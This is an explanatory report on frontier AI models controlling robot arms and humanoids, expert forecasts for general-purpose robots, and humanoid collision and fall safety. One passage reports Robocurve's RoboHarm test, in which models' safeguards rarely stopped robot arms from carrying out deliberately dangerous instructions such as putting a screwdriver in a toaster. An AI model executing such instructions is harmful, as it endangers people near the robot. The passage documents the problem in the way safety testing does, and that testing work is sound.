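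Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to more general progress.

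Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it there. The comparison also makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the teams were beginners. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch. However, Opus 4.7 did remove the delay before useful work can start, which often stops non-experts from using a robot at all.

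Writing code to handle objects has been harder. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a test in which models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs for seven manipulation tasks, the simplest of which was lifting a cube. The models did poorly unless people supplied ready-made functions. Automated debugging and a growing library of reusable code narrowed the gap, which suggests that the models needed to test and revise their programs.

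### GPT-6 Astra and its rivals

Newer models have since replaced all the models Anthropic tested. The largest improvement came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 and promoted mainly for its ability to use computers. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were impressive after five attempts. Other users showed it slicing cucumbers and driving a car around a car park.

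The best evidence that these demonstrations were not just luck comes from Robocurve. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes it as a public benefit corporation, founded in 2026 by two Harvard graduates, that builds open-source robot tests. When frontier models used real robot arms to put a block in a bowl, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time. Its successor, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and Astra in 19 of 20, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. With so few attempts, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as Fable 5's. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

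Robocurve's RoboHarm test gives a broader comparison because its tasks were unlike standard robot exercises. The instructions were deliberately dangerous, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, and the models' safeguards rarely stopped them. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a newer version of the specialised model in Anthropic's study, completed 6 of 71. The general models outperformed the specialised one, at least on unfamiliar tasks, reversing the result of Anthropic's arm tests. Robocurve published logs and video of every trial, so its figures are easier to check than a company's own demonstrations.

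Nvidia found a similar pattern in RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent in a continuous coding session | 74.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot directly | 66.3% |
| Best specialised robot model on the leaderboard | 51.0% |
| Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | 28.0% |

Astra had no fine-tuning on robot data. Nvidia reported a much lower score for its own robot model in the same test, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate Astra's lead. The 51.0% comes from the public leaderboard, not Nvidia's own runs, which makes that comparison less exact. Astra scored 8.5 percentage points higher as an agent than under direct control, but each completed task cost about $36.40 instead of $1.96, almost 19 times as much. The two specialised models made each decision in milliseconds.

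Humanoids remain harder to control. In Artificial Analysis's November test, the frontier models wrote code to direct the simulated G1 while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 points, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Argon scored 46.2 and 45.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months old, scored 46.1. Progress between versions was fast, except in grasping. No model loaded any laundry, and whenever a model managed to put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

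A real G1 has since done household work under Astra's direction. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech built a system called HomeBody, which let the robot explore a kitchen it had never seen and made a digital copy of the room. The copy stored the locations of objects that had left the robot's view, which made up for one of the main weaknesses in Anthropic's tests. The robot collected bags of coffee and threw away spoiled milk. In a second task, it searched its stored images for a person's medicine, opened the right drawer and handed over the tablets.

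Astra chose among five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and specified where to use them, while a gaming laptop calculated how the arm should move. If a grasp failed, the robot tried another grip or moved its feet, then reported the problem to Astra if that didn't help. HomeBody shows only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and parts of the video run at 14 times normal speed. It is good evidence that a frontier model can find its way around an unfamiliar room and plan a chore there, but much weaker evidence about how often the robot would succeed.

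### Could existing robots improve through software alone?

Days after Astra's release, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola argued in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that this kind of control could change how quickly robots improve. He compares a robot to the calculators, search engines and computers that AI models already use as tools. Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have adapted to that type of robot, so each new ability takes deliberate work. A frontier model runs in a data centre and is not tied to one body. If a manufacturer gave such a model access to a robot's sensors and motors, the robot could gain new abilities overnight without new hardware. Later improvements to the model would reach every connected robot at once.

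Isola's claim is mainly about how fast capability spreads. He accepts that frontier models still control robots far worse than dedicated systems do. He cites early results from Robocurve and from Waddle Labs, a start-up that lets AI agents control robots by writing code or calling smaller robot models.

Amelia Michael made a related argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), published less than three weeks before Astra came out. She observed that robot models had gained little from new frontier models, because a small vision-language model was already good enough to parse an instruction and identify objects. Robotics companies mostly made progress by collecting their own data. But she thought a sufficiently capable frontier model might bypass that data collection, in which case forecasts based on the growth of robot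 data would underestimate how fast robotics will progress.

Michael described two ways a frontier model could contribute to robotics. It might control robots itself, most likely by making the larger decisions and leaving the movements to smaller policies. Or it might help researchers train much better robot policies, for example by building simulations with realistic friction, inferring the missing hand movements and forces from existing video, or inventing a better training method. Developers could then train a capable policy with little new data from real robots.

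Astra's results support the first possibility more strongly than Michael's own evidence did. She had named Waddle Labs as one of the few companies that could benefit directly from better frontier models, but said she did not know how well its approach worked. She had also written that new frontier models did not seem to have much effect on robotics. Within weeks, a new one had beaten specialised models on several tests. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that it had "kind of shocked people" but was not very useful yet.

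Delay is the most obvious obstacle, but some of it comes from the software around the model. Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust the arms' speed and to send several commands without waiting for a new response each time. With the same model, successes at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average computing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72 an attempt, Laurente-Ticong reports. That is still far too slow and expensive for such a simple task, but another proportional improvement of the same size would bring it down to about a minute and a dollar.

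Sending a robot several commands at once works best when nothing unexpected happens while it carries them out. The longer a robot moves without new instructions, the longer it acts on an outdated view of the room. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, thinks Astra is not reactive enough to sudden changes to take over robotics. Such a robot is less suited to a kitchen with a child in it than to a laboratory bench.

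Reliable robot control is further away than the headline scores suggest. Astra's 19 out of 20 is impressive for a model that OpenAI did not build for robots, but a 95% success rate per step is too low for a long chore unless the robot can recover from its errors. Frontier models have an advantage here because they can often detect a failed step and try something else, and HomeBody relies on this. But they can also be confidently wrong about what they see, as with the bin and the glass door, and the errors they don't detect go uncorrected.

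Dexterity is probably the hardest of these problems to solve with a better frontier model alone. A robot has to react quickly, because cloth shifts and objects slip within a fraction of a second of being touched. Hardware also limits dexterity. Simple grippers have no sense of touch, and a software update can't add one. HomeBody's finger motors overheated during long use, and about 8% of Robocurve's RoboHarm trials ended because an arm overheated.

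Isola's argument still has force despite these limits. A frontier model would often be slower and more expensive than a good specialised policy, if the robot already has one. But an arm in a workshop or laboratory that no engineer has had time to program usually sits idle, so a slow model that gets most simple tasks right would be an improvement. Project Fetch suggests that the model could also do much of the setup. The argument is strongest for connected arms that do undemanding work, and weakest for humanoids and delicate handling.

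There is less evidence for Michael's idea that frontier models will make robot training much faster. Understanding Robots expects roboticists to use Astra to produce simulations and training data, and HomeBody's copy of the kitchen is a modest example of a frontier model building a virtual room. But copying a kitchen's layout is easier than predicting how a wet glass will slide between two fingers. Michael notes that AI coding agents had not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, which might mean progress depends on real-world data that no model can infer. She also thinks ordinary VLA training might succeed first and make help from frontier models largely irrelevant.

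OpenAI has nevertheless reorganised its robotics work around general models. In autumn 2026 it disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. It said it had expected to build robots on video models such as Sora, but then found that it could apply general models directly. It is still developing its own humanoid. The decision shows what OpenAI believes, but it is not independent evidence that the approach works. The company was also under pressure to cut costs.

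Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reads the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem. He still expects robots to need small, specialised models that run on board without a constant network connection. Running on board matters most for legged humanoids, which can't stop and wait if the connection fails. Russ Tedrake, an MIT roboticist who also heads Walden Robotics, points out that robotics companies have experience from factories and other real workplaces that AI laboratories may lack.

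## When do experts expect general-purpose robots?

Public forecasts for general-purpose robots range from a few years to several decades. Forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will improve, and they are also predicting different things. Some mean a useful home robot, others a machine that handles objects as well as a person does, and others robots in millions of homes and workplaces.

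### What the forecasts predict

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, wants a robot that can do household work for six months or a year after being asked once. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that an owner could ask for dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays and a weekly chat about the shopping. When Patel pressed him for a date, he gave a median estimate of five years, or about 2030.

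Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave a much vaguer forecast in March 2025, when he told journalists that humanoids were a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. He specified no task, success rate or price, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Ryan Julian, the former DeepMind researcher, told ChinaTalk that a robot that could read the manual and assemble furniture it had never seen was "maybe 10 to 20 years out".

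Most of these forecasters have money at stake, including the sceptics. Rodney Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he isn't building humanoids (*Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, 2025). Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, doubts that humanoids will become butlers or surgeons even within ten years (The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines use the mixture of methods he recommends. Falkoff, who expects gradual change, invests in robotics companies (*When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?*, 2025). O'Brien's *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* (2025) is the source for Elon Musk's first date for Optimus.

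| Forecaster | Made in | What would happen | When | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2022 | People can probably buy an Optimus | 2025–2027 | Heads Tesla, which makes Optimus |
| Jensen Huang | March 2025 | Humanoids overcome their main problems | A few years | Heads Nvidia, which sells robot chips and software |
| James Falkoff | March 2025 | Powerful robot models appear but need extra data for each task | Next few years | Invests in robotics |
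| Rodney Brooks | March 2025 | Robot hands in use are still "pathetic" beside human ones | Beyond 2036 | Runs a maker of wheeled robots |
| Sergey Levine | 2025 | A robot runs a household by itself | 2030 (median) | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
| Ken Goldberg | September 2025 | Humanoids become butlers or surgeons | After 2035 | Co-founded Ambi Robotics |
| Rodney Brooks | September 2025 | A humanoid with even minimal dexterity first makes a profit | After 2035 | Runs a maker of wheeled robots |
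| Kai Williams, Understanding AI | September 2026 | Robots overcome all the main obstacles to wide use | Many years, maybe decades | None apparent |
| Elon Musk | December 2026 | Tesla makes a useful Optimus at scale | Around the end of 2027 | Heads Tesla |

The people in the table chose to speak publicly, so counting them doesn't show what most roboticists believe. Goldberg says that most of his colleagues still favour traditional engineering over the idea that data alone will solve robotics, but he is on one side of that debate. Company founders aren't always optimistic either. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, has compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

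Forecasts of mass adoption are the boldest. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites the head of a humanoid company who expects humanoids in 10% of US households (about 13 million) by 2030. Starting from the roughly 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026, production would have to grow almost fourfold every year, even if every robot went to an American home. Production grew about that fast in 2026, but mostly for Chinese customers who wanted robots for shows, research and reception desks.

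Brooks says no technology has ever spread so quickly. His example of surprisingly fast growth is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches increased 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, humanoid production would reach about 1.25 million a year in 2036.

### The case for a few years

Levine focuses more on when robots will start to improve through use than on when they will be finished. A company first makes a robot good enough at one narrow job that a customer wants it. A person works alongside it, corrects its mistakes and gives it hints. The company trains the next model on this experience, and customers then trust the robot with more work. Roboticists call this loop a data flywheel. A robot that starts by making coffee might eventually run the coffee shop. Levine compares this progress to that of coding assistants, which at first completed single functions and later took on larger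 tasks.

Teaching the robot could also become easier as it improves. While developing π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, Physical Intelligence found that a sufficiently competent robot could learn from spoken instructions such as "put the cup in the sink", instead of needing a person to steer its arms. On the podcast Automated, Levine says that useful experience comes from the "zone of proximal development", a term from child psychology for tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone.

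Patel objected that companies had already deployed language models very widely, and the models had not obviously learned every job from being used. Levine replied that developers do study their models' failures and correct them, and that physical mistakes are easier to notice. Anyone can see that a shirt is badly folded, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. This argument is convincing for laundry but less so for mistakes whose effects show up later, such as leaving food out of the fridge for too long.

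Levine's estimate also assumes that research goes well, with some luck. He thinks the remaining problems require a new combination of known ideas rather than deeply different ones, but that combining them can be just as hard. He declined to say what share of physical work robots would do in five years. Patel had pointed out that AI companies' revenue was only about a thousandth of the value of all knowledge work, although their models seemed able to do much of it. Similarly, a robot could be a capable housekeeper in 2030 without robots doing most manual labour by then.

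Much of the evidence since then supports Levine's optimism about the pace of research. Within months, robots did most of the chores on Holson's first list, learned tasks from a single demonstration, and finished over half of their chores in unfamiliar homes. General AI models also began to control robot arms without robot training. But the longest of the one-demonstration tasks took ten minutes, and six months is about 26,000 times as long. A housekeeper's job is mostly separate short chores, so that ratio overstates the gap, but someone would still have to deal with every failure.

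Musk and Huang expect the approach that produced chatbots to work for humanoids too. Musk has predicted that robots will surpass human surgeons within five years. O'Brien reports that the consultancy McKinsey counted about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids. That money helps by paying for data, robots and engineers, but heavy investment is weak evidence that a product is close. Investors also backed dozens of self-driving start-ups in the 2010s.

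### The case for a decade or more

Brooks's main argument is that nobody has developed a way to record, store and play back touch as people already do with speech, images and text. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models improved dramatically when developers trained neural networks on huge datasets. In each case, Brooks points out, engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech software splits sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs. Image networks have a structure modelled on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which already represents speech in symbols.

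Human hands depend heavily on touch. They have about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in their hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks says Figure and Tesla are trying to teach robots dexterity from video alone, and he concludes that robots can't learn it that way.

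The match demonstration also suggests a limit to this argument, because the woman did eventually light the match. A slow and clumsy robot might be good enough for some jobs, although the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand, which most robots can't. Robots have also used cameras to do tasks that experts expected to require touch. Brooks cited two of Holson's chores, hanging a dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off a hand, to show how much robots had to learn. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robot had washed peanut butter off its gripper, though it did not hang the shirt.

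Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical policy reacts to the latest sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go. If he is right, researchers will need a different kind of policy and better sensors, not just more recordings.

Even without the problem of touch, Brooks would expect a long wait. He wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology reach a working robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he separates the pace of research, publicity, large-scale deployment and economic change. Once a method works, researchers may improve it every six months. He thinks people mistakenly expect businesses to adopt it at the same pace, when adoption typically takes 20 years or more, even for software.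 He estimates that reshaping an economy takes over 50 years.

Kai Williams of Understanding AI reached a similar conclusion after interviewing many roboticists, and he adds an economic reason for slow progress. Conventional automation has usually taken over any single task valuable enough to justify months of engineering. The remaining jobs vary more, so a robot has to be fairly general before many customers want it. This is a problem for Levine's loop, which needs narrow jobs to get started. Jagdeep Singh, head of Rhoda AI, thinks there are plenty of narrow jobs and says his company is working on more than 100 in factories and warehouses. But the Galbot robot that Williams watched took about 40 seconds to move each box of medicine, and the company said newer installations were only twice as fast.

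### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, expresses the shortage of robot data as a length of time. His argument has four steps:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
2. Robots need a different kind of data, which pairs video with the robot's movements, and the internet contains almost none of it.
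3. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 amounted to about one year.
4. At that rate of collection, robots would have as much data as chatbots in about 100,000 years.

The first step is plausible. A hypothetical collection of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 11 trillion words, which would take someone about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Goldberg takes the estimate from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, so the two camps don't dispute the figure. He has also given the same number for text alone, which suggests it is only a rough guide.

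The final step is the weakest, because the rate of collection has not stayed the same. Three months after Goldberg's article, Generalist reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years. By April 2026 it had half a million hours, or 57 years. If the dataset kept growing by the same proportion, it would reach 100,000 years in about 2031. Growth may well slow, and Goldberg might not count all of this data, since some of it comes from people wearing devices rather than from robots. But Goldberg and Euchner's *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* still described a 100,000-year gap in January 2026, when the gap in hours had already shrunk to a few thousandfold.

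Closing the remaining gap depends partly on money. A hundred thousand years of data is about 877 million hours. Paying people a hypothetical $20 an hour to collect it would cost about $17.5 billion, which is too much for most start-ups but not for the largest technology companies. Robots could also collect data by themselves. If Tesla's planned 10,000 to 20,000 practice robots worked 20 hours a day, they would take 6 to 12 years to collect the same amount.

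It is less clear that robots need that much data. Goldberg thinks they may need more than language models do, because physical work is more complex. But vision-language-action models (VLAs) already get some of their knowledge from the internet's text and images. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had trained on. By that measure, a person takes in more data from a few years of seeing than from 100,000 years of reading. Children show that dexterity doesn't require thousands of years of practice, but they also have evolved brains and a sense of touch, so their example doesn't tell us how much data a robot needs.

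Human video is the most promising substitute for robot data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. But he says software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Later experiments suggest that imprecise movements are still useful. Zheng and colleagues extracted only estimates of hand movements from video, but these made robots more capable. Figure's robots did far better in unfamiliar homes after training on human behaviour.

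Goldberg's objection to simulation has held up better, since simulators still model the contact between fingers and objects poorly.

Goldberg proposes that instead of waiting for the data, companies use traditional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then let them collect data as they work. This kind of engineering divides a problem into parts that engineers can test separately, such as planning an arm's path. Ambi's machines combine it with learned models, and in four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years' worth of data. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps.

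This is close to Levine's loop, since both men want working robots to collect the data for better ones. But Levine expects a general learned model to start the process, while Goldberg relies more on engineering. There is reason to doubt that either route leads quickly to a household robot. Twenty-two years of data from handling parcels is much less varied than 22 years of data from different homes would be, and Ambi's own example of a new skill is stacking parcels instead of sorting them.

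### Self-driving cars as a precedent

In a 2026 essay quoted by Understanding AI, roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins say robot manipulation today "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". They also say "there is a real breakthrough". Researchers in 2015 had good reason to be excited too, because self-driving cars already worked impressively in demonstrations.

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son would reach driving age in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need a licence. Ford announced in 2016 that it would mass-produce cars with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected driverless cars to handle most of its rides within five years and car ownership to "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

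By September 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, ran driverless taxis in 11 cities. Its cars crashed less often than human drivers where they operated. But nobody could buy a fully self-driving car, and driverless taxis served only a few urban areas. If manipulation is now where driving was in 2015 and progresses at the same speed, useful but limited services would arrive in about 2037. This estimate is rough at best, because it is based on a single technology.

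The comparison with self-driving cars holds best for rare situations and for human help that users don't see. Waymo's cars can handle traffic lights that have lost power, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm what they see. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked at once that replies were slow and stationary cars blocked junctions. Home robots that rely on remote experts could have the same problem, since a power cut or a faulty update would affect many of them at once.

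Levine gives three reasons why robots might progress faster than self-driving cars did. Machine perception is much better than when Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. Modern AI models also have some common sense, so a robot can guess what a "slippery floor" sign means without having to learn by falling. Finally, most mistakes with dishes or laundry are minor enough to correct and learn from. Levine says parents would never let a child learn to drive alone, but might let one wash dishes. This difference is real, but it doesn't extend to household tasks where a mistake could seriously injure someone, such as handling hot oil or helping a frail person out of bed.

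Other differences between self-driving cars and robots favour the sceptics. Levine himself calls manipulation a much harder problem than driving in some ways, and homes vary more than roads. Brooks points out that a car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid has around 80 joints. Carmakers already knew how to build durable cars, whereas humanoid makers are still working on hands that last. A Waymo that can't handle a situation can pull over and wait for help, but a legged robot has to keep balancing.

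Self-driving cars are a better precedent for some robots than for others. Rivière and Denain found that robots that mainly need to navigate are already in commercial use. A wheeled robot that folds laundry in a hotel could spread faster than driverless taxis did, because it can stop safely and its mistakes do little damage. A legged robot that looks after an elderly person has most of the problems of a self-driving car and several others.

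### How past forecasts turned out

Company leaders have a poor record of predicting progress in self-driving cars. Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. Brooks chose the examples, so the list may exaggerate how wrong the industry was, but predictions by Urmson, Ford and Zimmer were also far off.

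Musk is also on course to miss his forecast for Optimus. In 2022 he said that people could probably buy one within three to five years, or between 2025 and 2027. As of late 2026, Tesla had not delivered one to any outside customer, and it planned to supply companies first, around the end of 2027. The forecast could still come true in late 2027, but only if Tesla meets its new schedule and also sells to the public by then.

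Less dramatic forecasts have been more accurate. Falkoff predicted in March 2025 that powerful robot models would appear within a few years but would need additional data for each task. Generalist's GEN-1, released 13 months later, needed about an hour of robot data per task. Levine hoped in 2025 that a robot would be doing something people really wanted within one or two years. Physical Intelligence's partners have since used its models for jobs such as packing online orders. The start of his loop therefore seems roughly on schedule, but these deployments don't test his 2030 date for a robot housekeeper.

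Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every year. He thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he expected electric cars to reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 9%. His clearest error in the other direction was predicting that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He accepts that Waymo offered something similar in San Francisco in 2024, but notes that people assist the cars remotely and that the cars don't always stop where he asks.

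In many of these predictions, Brooks says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they count as correct even if it never happens. This makes his record look somewhat better than it is. The predictions are good evidence that executives' dates were too early, but they don't show that Brooks can tell when a technology will arrive. He also grades himself, though when he declared in 2026 that 50 US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he made the test harder for himself by counting services with remote helpers as driverless.

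In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks maintains that robots able to get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter, will not be on sale before 2030 or affordable before 2035. He now thinks even those dates may be too early, because no laboratory had demonstrated this ability when he wrote. Soon afterwards, Figure's test in 30 homes showed that robots could do chores in homes they had not seen before, but not that they could cope with almost any home. Brooks also expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040, which is more optimistic than his reputation suggests.

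Past forecasts give good reason to distrust early dates for finished products, especially from people who sell them. But robots in the laboratory have recently done better than many experts predicted, so there is less reason to expect slow progress in research. A robot that does several household chores with some remote help seems plausible by 2030. One that runs a home unaided for six months seems unlikely by then, because research would have to stay fast and demonstrations would have to become products unusually quickly.

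### What would support an earlier or later date

How often a person has to help the robots would be more informative than the number sold, because many buyers don't need them to do useful work. If companies published that rate, and it fell while their robots took on more kinds of tasks in more homes, Levine's loop would be working. If each new customer still needed weeks of data collection and a remote operator, companies would be selling more robots without making them more general.

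Another test is whether experience at one job improves performance at others. If a model learns from a year of packing parcels and then needs less data to learn to load a dishwasher, that would show that narrow jobs can lead to general skill. If it only gets better at packing, companies will have to collect data for each new job, and the data gap will matter much more.

The best test of Brooks's argument about touch would be tasks where a robot's cameras can't see, such as finding a particular shirt in a full gym bag. If robots did these tasks reliably without touch sensors, that would be strong evidence against him. If they succeeded only after gaining a good sense of touch, he would have been right about the obstacle, but his date could still be wrong if good touch sensors arrive quickly.

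Independent tests also matter because companies choose most of the current tests. A success rate above 90% on varied chores in homes chosen by an outside group, with every failure counted, would justify a much earlier estimate, while a rate still near Figure's 56% despite ten times as much data would justify a later one. Evidence from Tesla will come sooner. If outside companies have Optimus robots by the end of 2027 and order more after using them for a year, the delay between demonstration and product may be shorter than Brooks expects.

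## How can robots injure people, and do present safeguards prevent it?

A robot can hurt someone without having general skills, so part of the danger does not depend on which forecast is right. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German engineering research institute, lists five ways a humanoid can injure people: it can walk into someone, hit someone with its hand or an object it is holding, fall on someone, make a wrong movement because of a software fault, or drop what it is carrying.

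### Energy and force

A falling humanoid releases energy equal to its mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. A moving arm's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 5 kg arm moving at 2 metres per second has ½ × 5 × 2², or 10 joules, about a sixtieth as much.

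A person would rarely absorb all 620 joules. A robot that topples against a standing adult may push the adult aside and hit the floor with most of its energy. A toddler, or someone lying down or trapped against a wall, could absorb much more. The top of a falling robot moves fastest. If a 1.8-metre humanoid fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 26 km/h.

How badly a robot injures someone depends on how suddenly the body stops it. The average force equals the robot's kinetic energy divided by the stopping distance, so 100 joules absorbed over 2 centimetres produces 5,000 newtons, about the weight of half a tonne. Soft padding that increases the stopping distance to 10 centimetres reduces the force to 1,000 newtons. A sharp edge makes the injury worse by concentrating the force on a small area of skin.

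### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Some factory arms, called collaborative robots or cobots, work next to people without a fence. In 2016 the international standards body ISO published ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on the force and pressure of their contact with people. The limits are now in ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for industrial robot systems. They are based largely on the force and pressure at which volunteers began to feel pain, so they are meant to be well below the level that causes injury.

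The limit on contact force depends on the part of the body. For a brief bump, Fraunhofer's guide gives 220 newtons for the abdomen, 280 for the hand and fingers, and 440 for the thigh and knee. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are half as high if the robot traps the person, who then can't recoil. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't set a higher limit for brief blows to the head.

Engineers can estimate the peak force of a bump with the formula F = v√(μk), where v is the speed at impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the two masses according to 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body). ISO/TS 15066 treats the chest as a 40 kg mass behind a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. If the 5 kg arm hits the chest at 2 metres per second, it carries only 10 joules of kinetic energy, but the peak force is about 670 newtons. The chest's limit is 280 newtons, so the arm would have to slow to about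 0.84 metres per second.

Engineers also measure the force of collisions. Fraunhofer IFF's *Collision Testing with Robots for Mechanical Risk Analysis* describes sensors with springs and shock-absorbing materials that imitate different parts of the body. In 2023, ISO published a standard method for these tests, which Fraunhofer IFF researchers helped draft, according to the institute's *Human-Robot Collaboration*.

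### Measured collisions with a small humanoid

Fraunhofer IPA tested a Unitree G1, which is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kg. Each test result is an average of at least three trials, except the one for the faster arm movement, which the guide gives only approximately.

| Robot's movement | Part of the robot that hit the sensor | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Arm swinging down 30 cm in 0.7 seconds | Hand | 190 N |
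| Same swing in half the time | Hand | About 500 N |
| Walking at about 1 metre per second | Hand | 220 N |
| Walking at about 1 metre per second | Knee | 420 N |
| Walking at about 1 metre per second | Chest | 510 N |
| Walking at about 1 metre per second | Belly | 530 N |

Fraunhofer IPA (2026) published results from a wider set of G1 tests in May. It again reported collision forces above 500 newtons, which it described as far above the standard's pain thresholds.

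A walking G1 can exceed the limits for some body parts, but not necessarily for all of them. The sensor in the 2025 guide had a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the value that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to the hand, and softer parts of the body would experience less force. By the formula above, the 530-newton collision would produce roughly 310 newtons on the chest of someone who couldn't step back, which is slightly over its limit. On the abdomen it would produce about 190 newtons, which is slightly under its limit.

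According to the guide, light collisions with a G1 can be expected to cause temporary injuries, but larger, heavier humanoids could cause permanent ones. The guide gives forces for arm movements and walking, but not for a fall. If a G1's centre of mass dropped 0.65 metres, the fall would release about 220 joules.

### Why an emergency stop can make a legged robot fall

An emergency stop on an industrial arm either cuts the power at once (a category 0 stop) or slows the arm under control and then cuts the power (a category 1 stop). Brakes then hold the joints. Neither kind of stop works well for a humanoid that must keep moving to stay upright. Locking its joints does not help much, because a rigid robot on small feet can still topple if it stops in mid-stride.

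In a category 2 stop, the machine stops moving but its motors stay powered. A humanoid could use this kind of stop to keep its balance while standing still. But its balance would then depend on the battery, motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason someone pressed the stop button.

A better option is for the robot to kneel or sit down before it cuts the power, but this takes time and working legs. An Agility Digit with the loose-cable fault, for example, could have fallen while trying to do so. The robot also has to sit down before its battery runs out, since Fraunhofer lists an empty battery among the causes of falls. In the institute's test of mixed standing and walking, the G1 lasted 1 hour 49 minutes.

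### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

Industrial robots have a much longer safety record than humanoids. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years of federal records. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In 78% of cases, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Layne searched the records by keyword, so the count may be too low.

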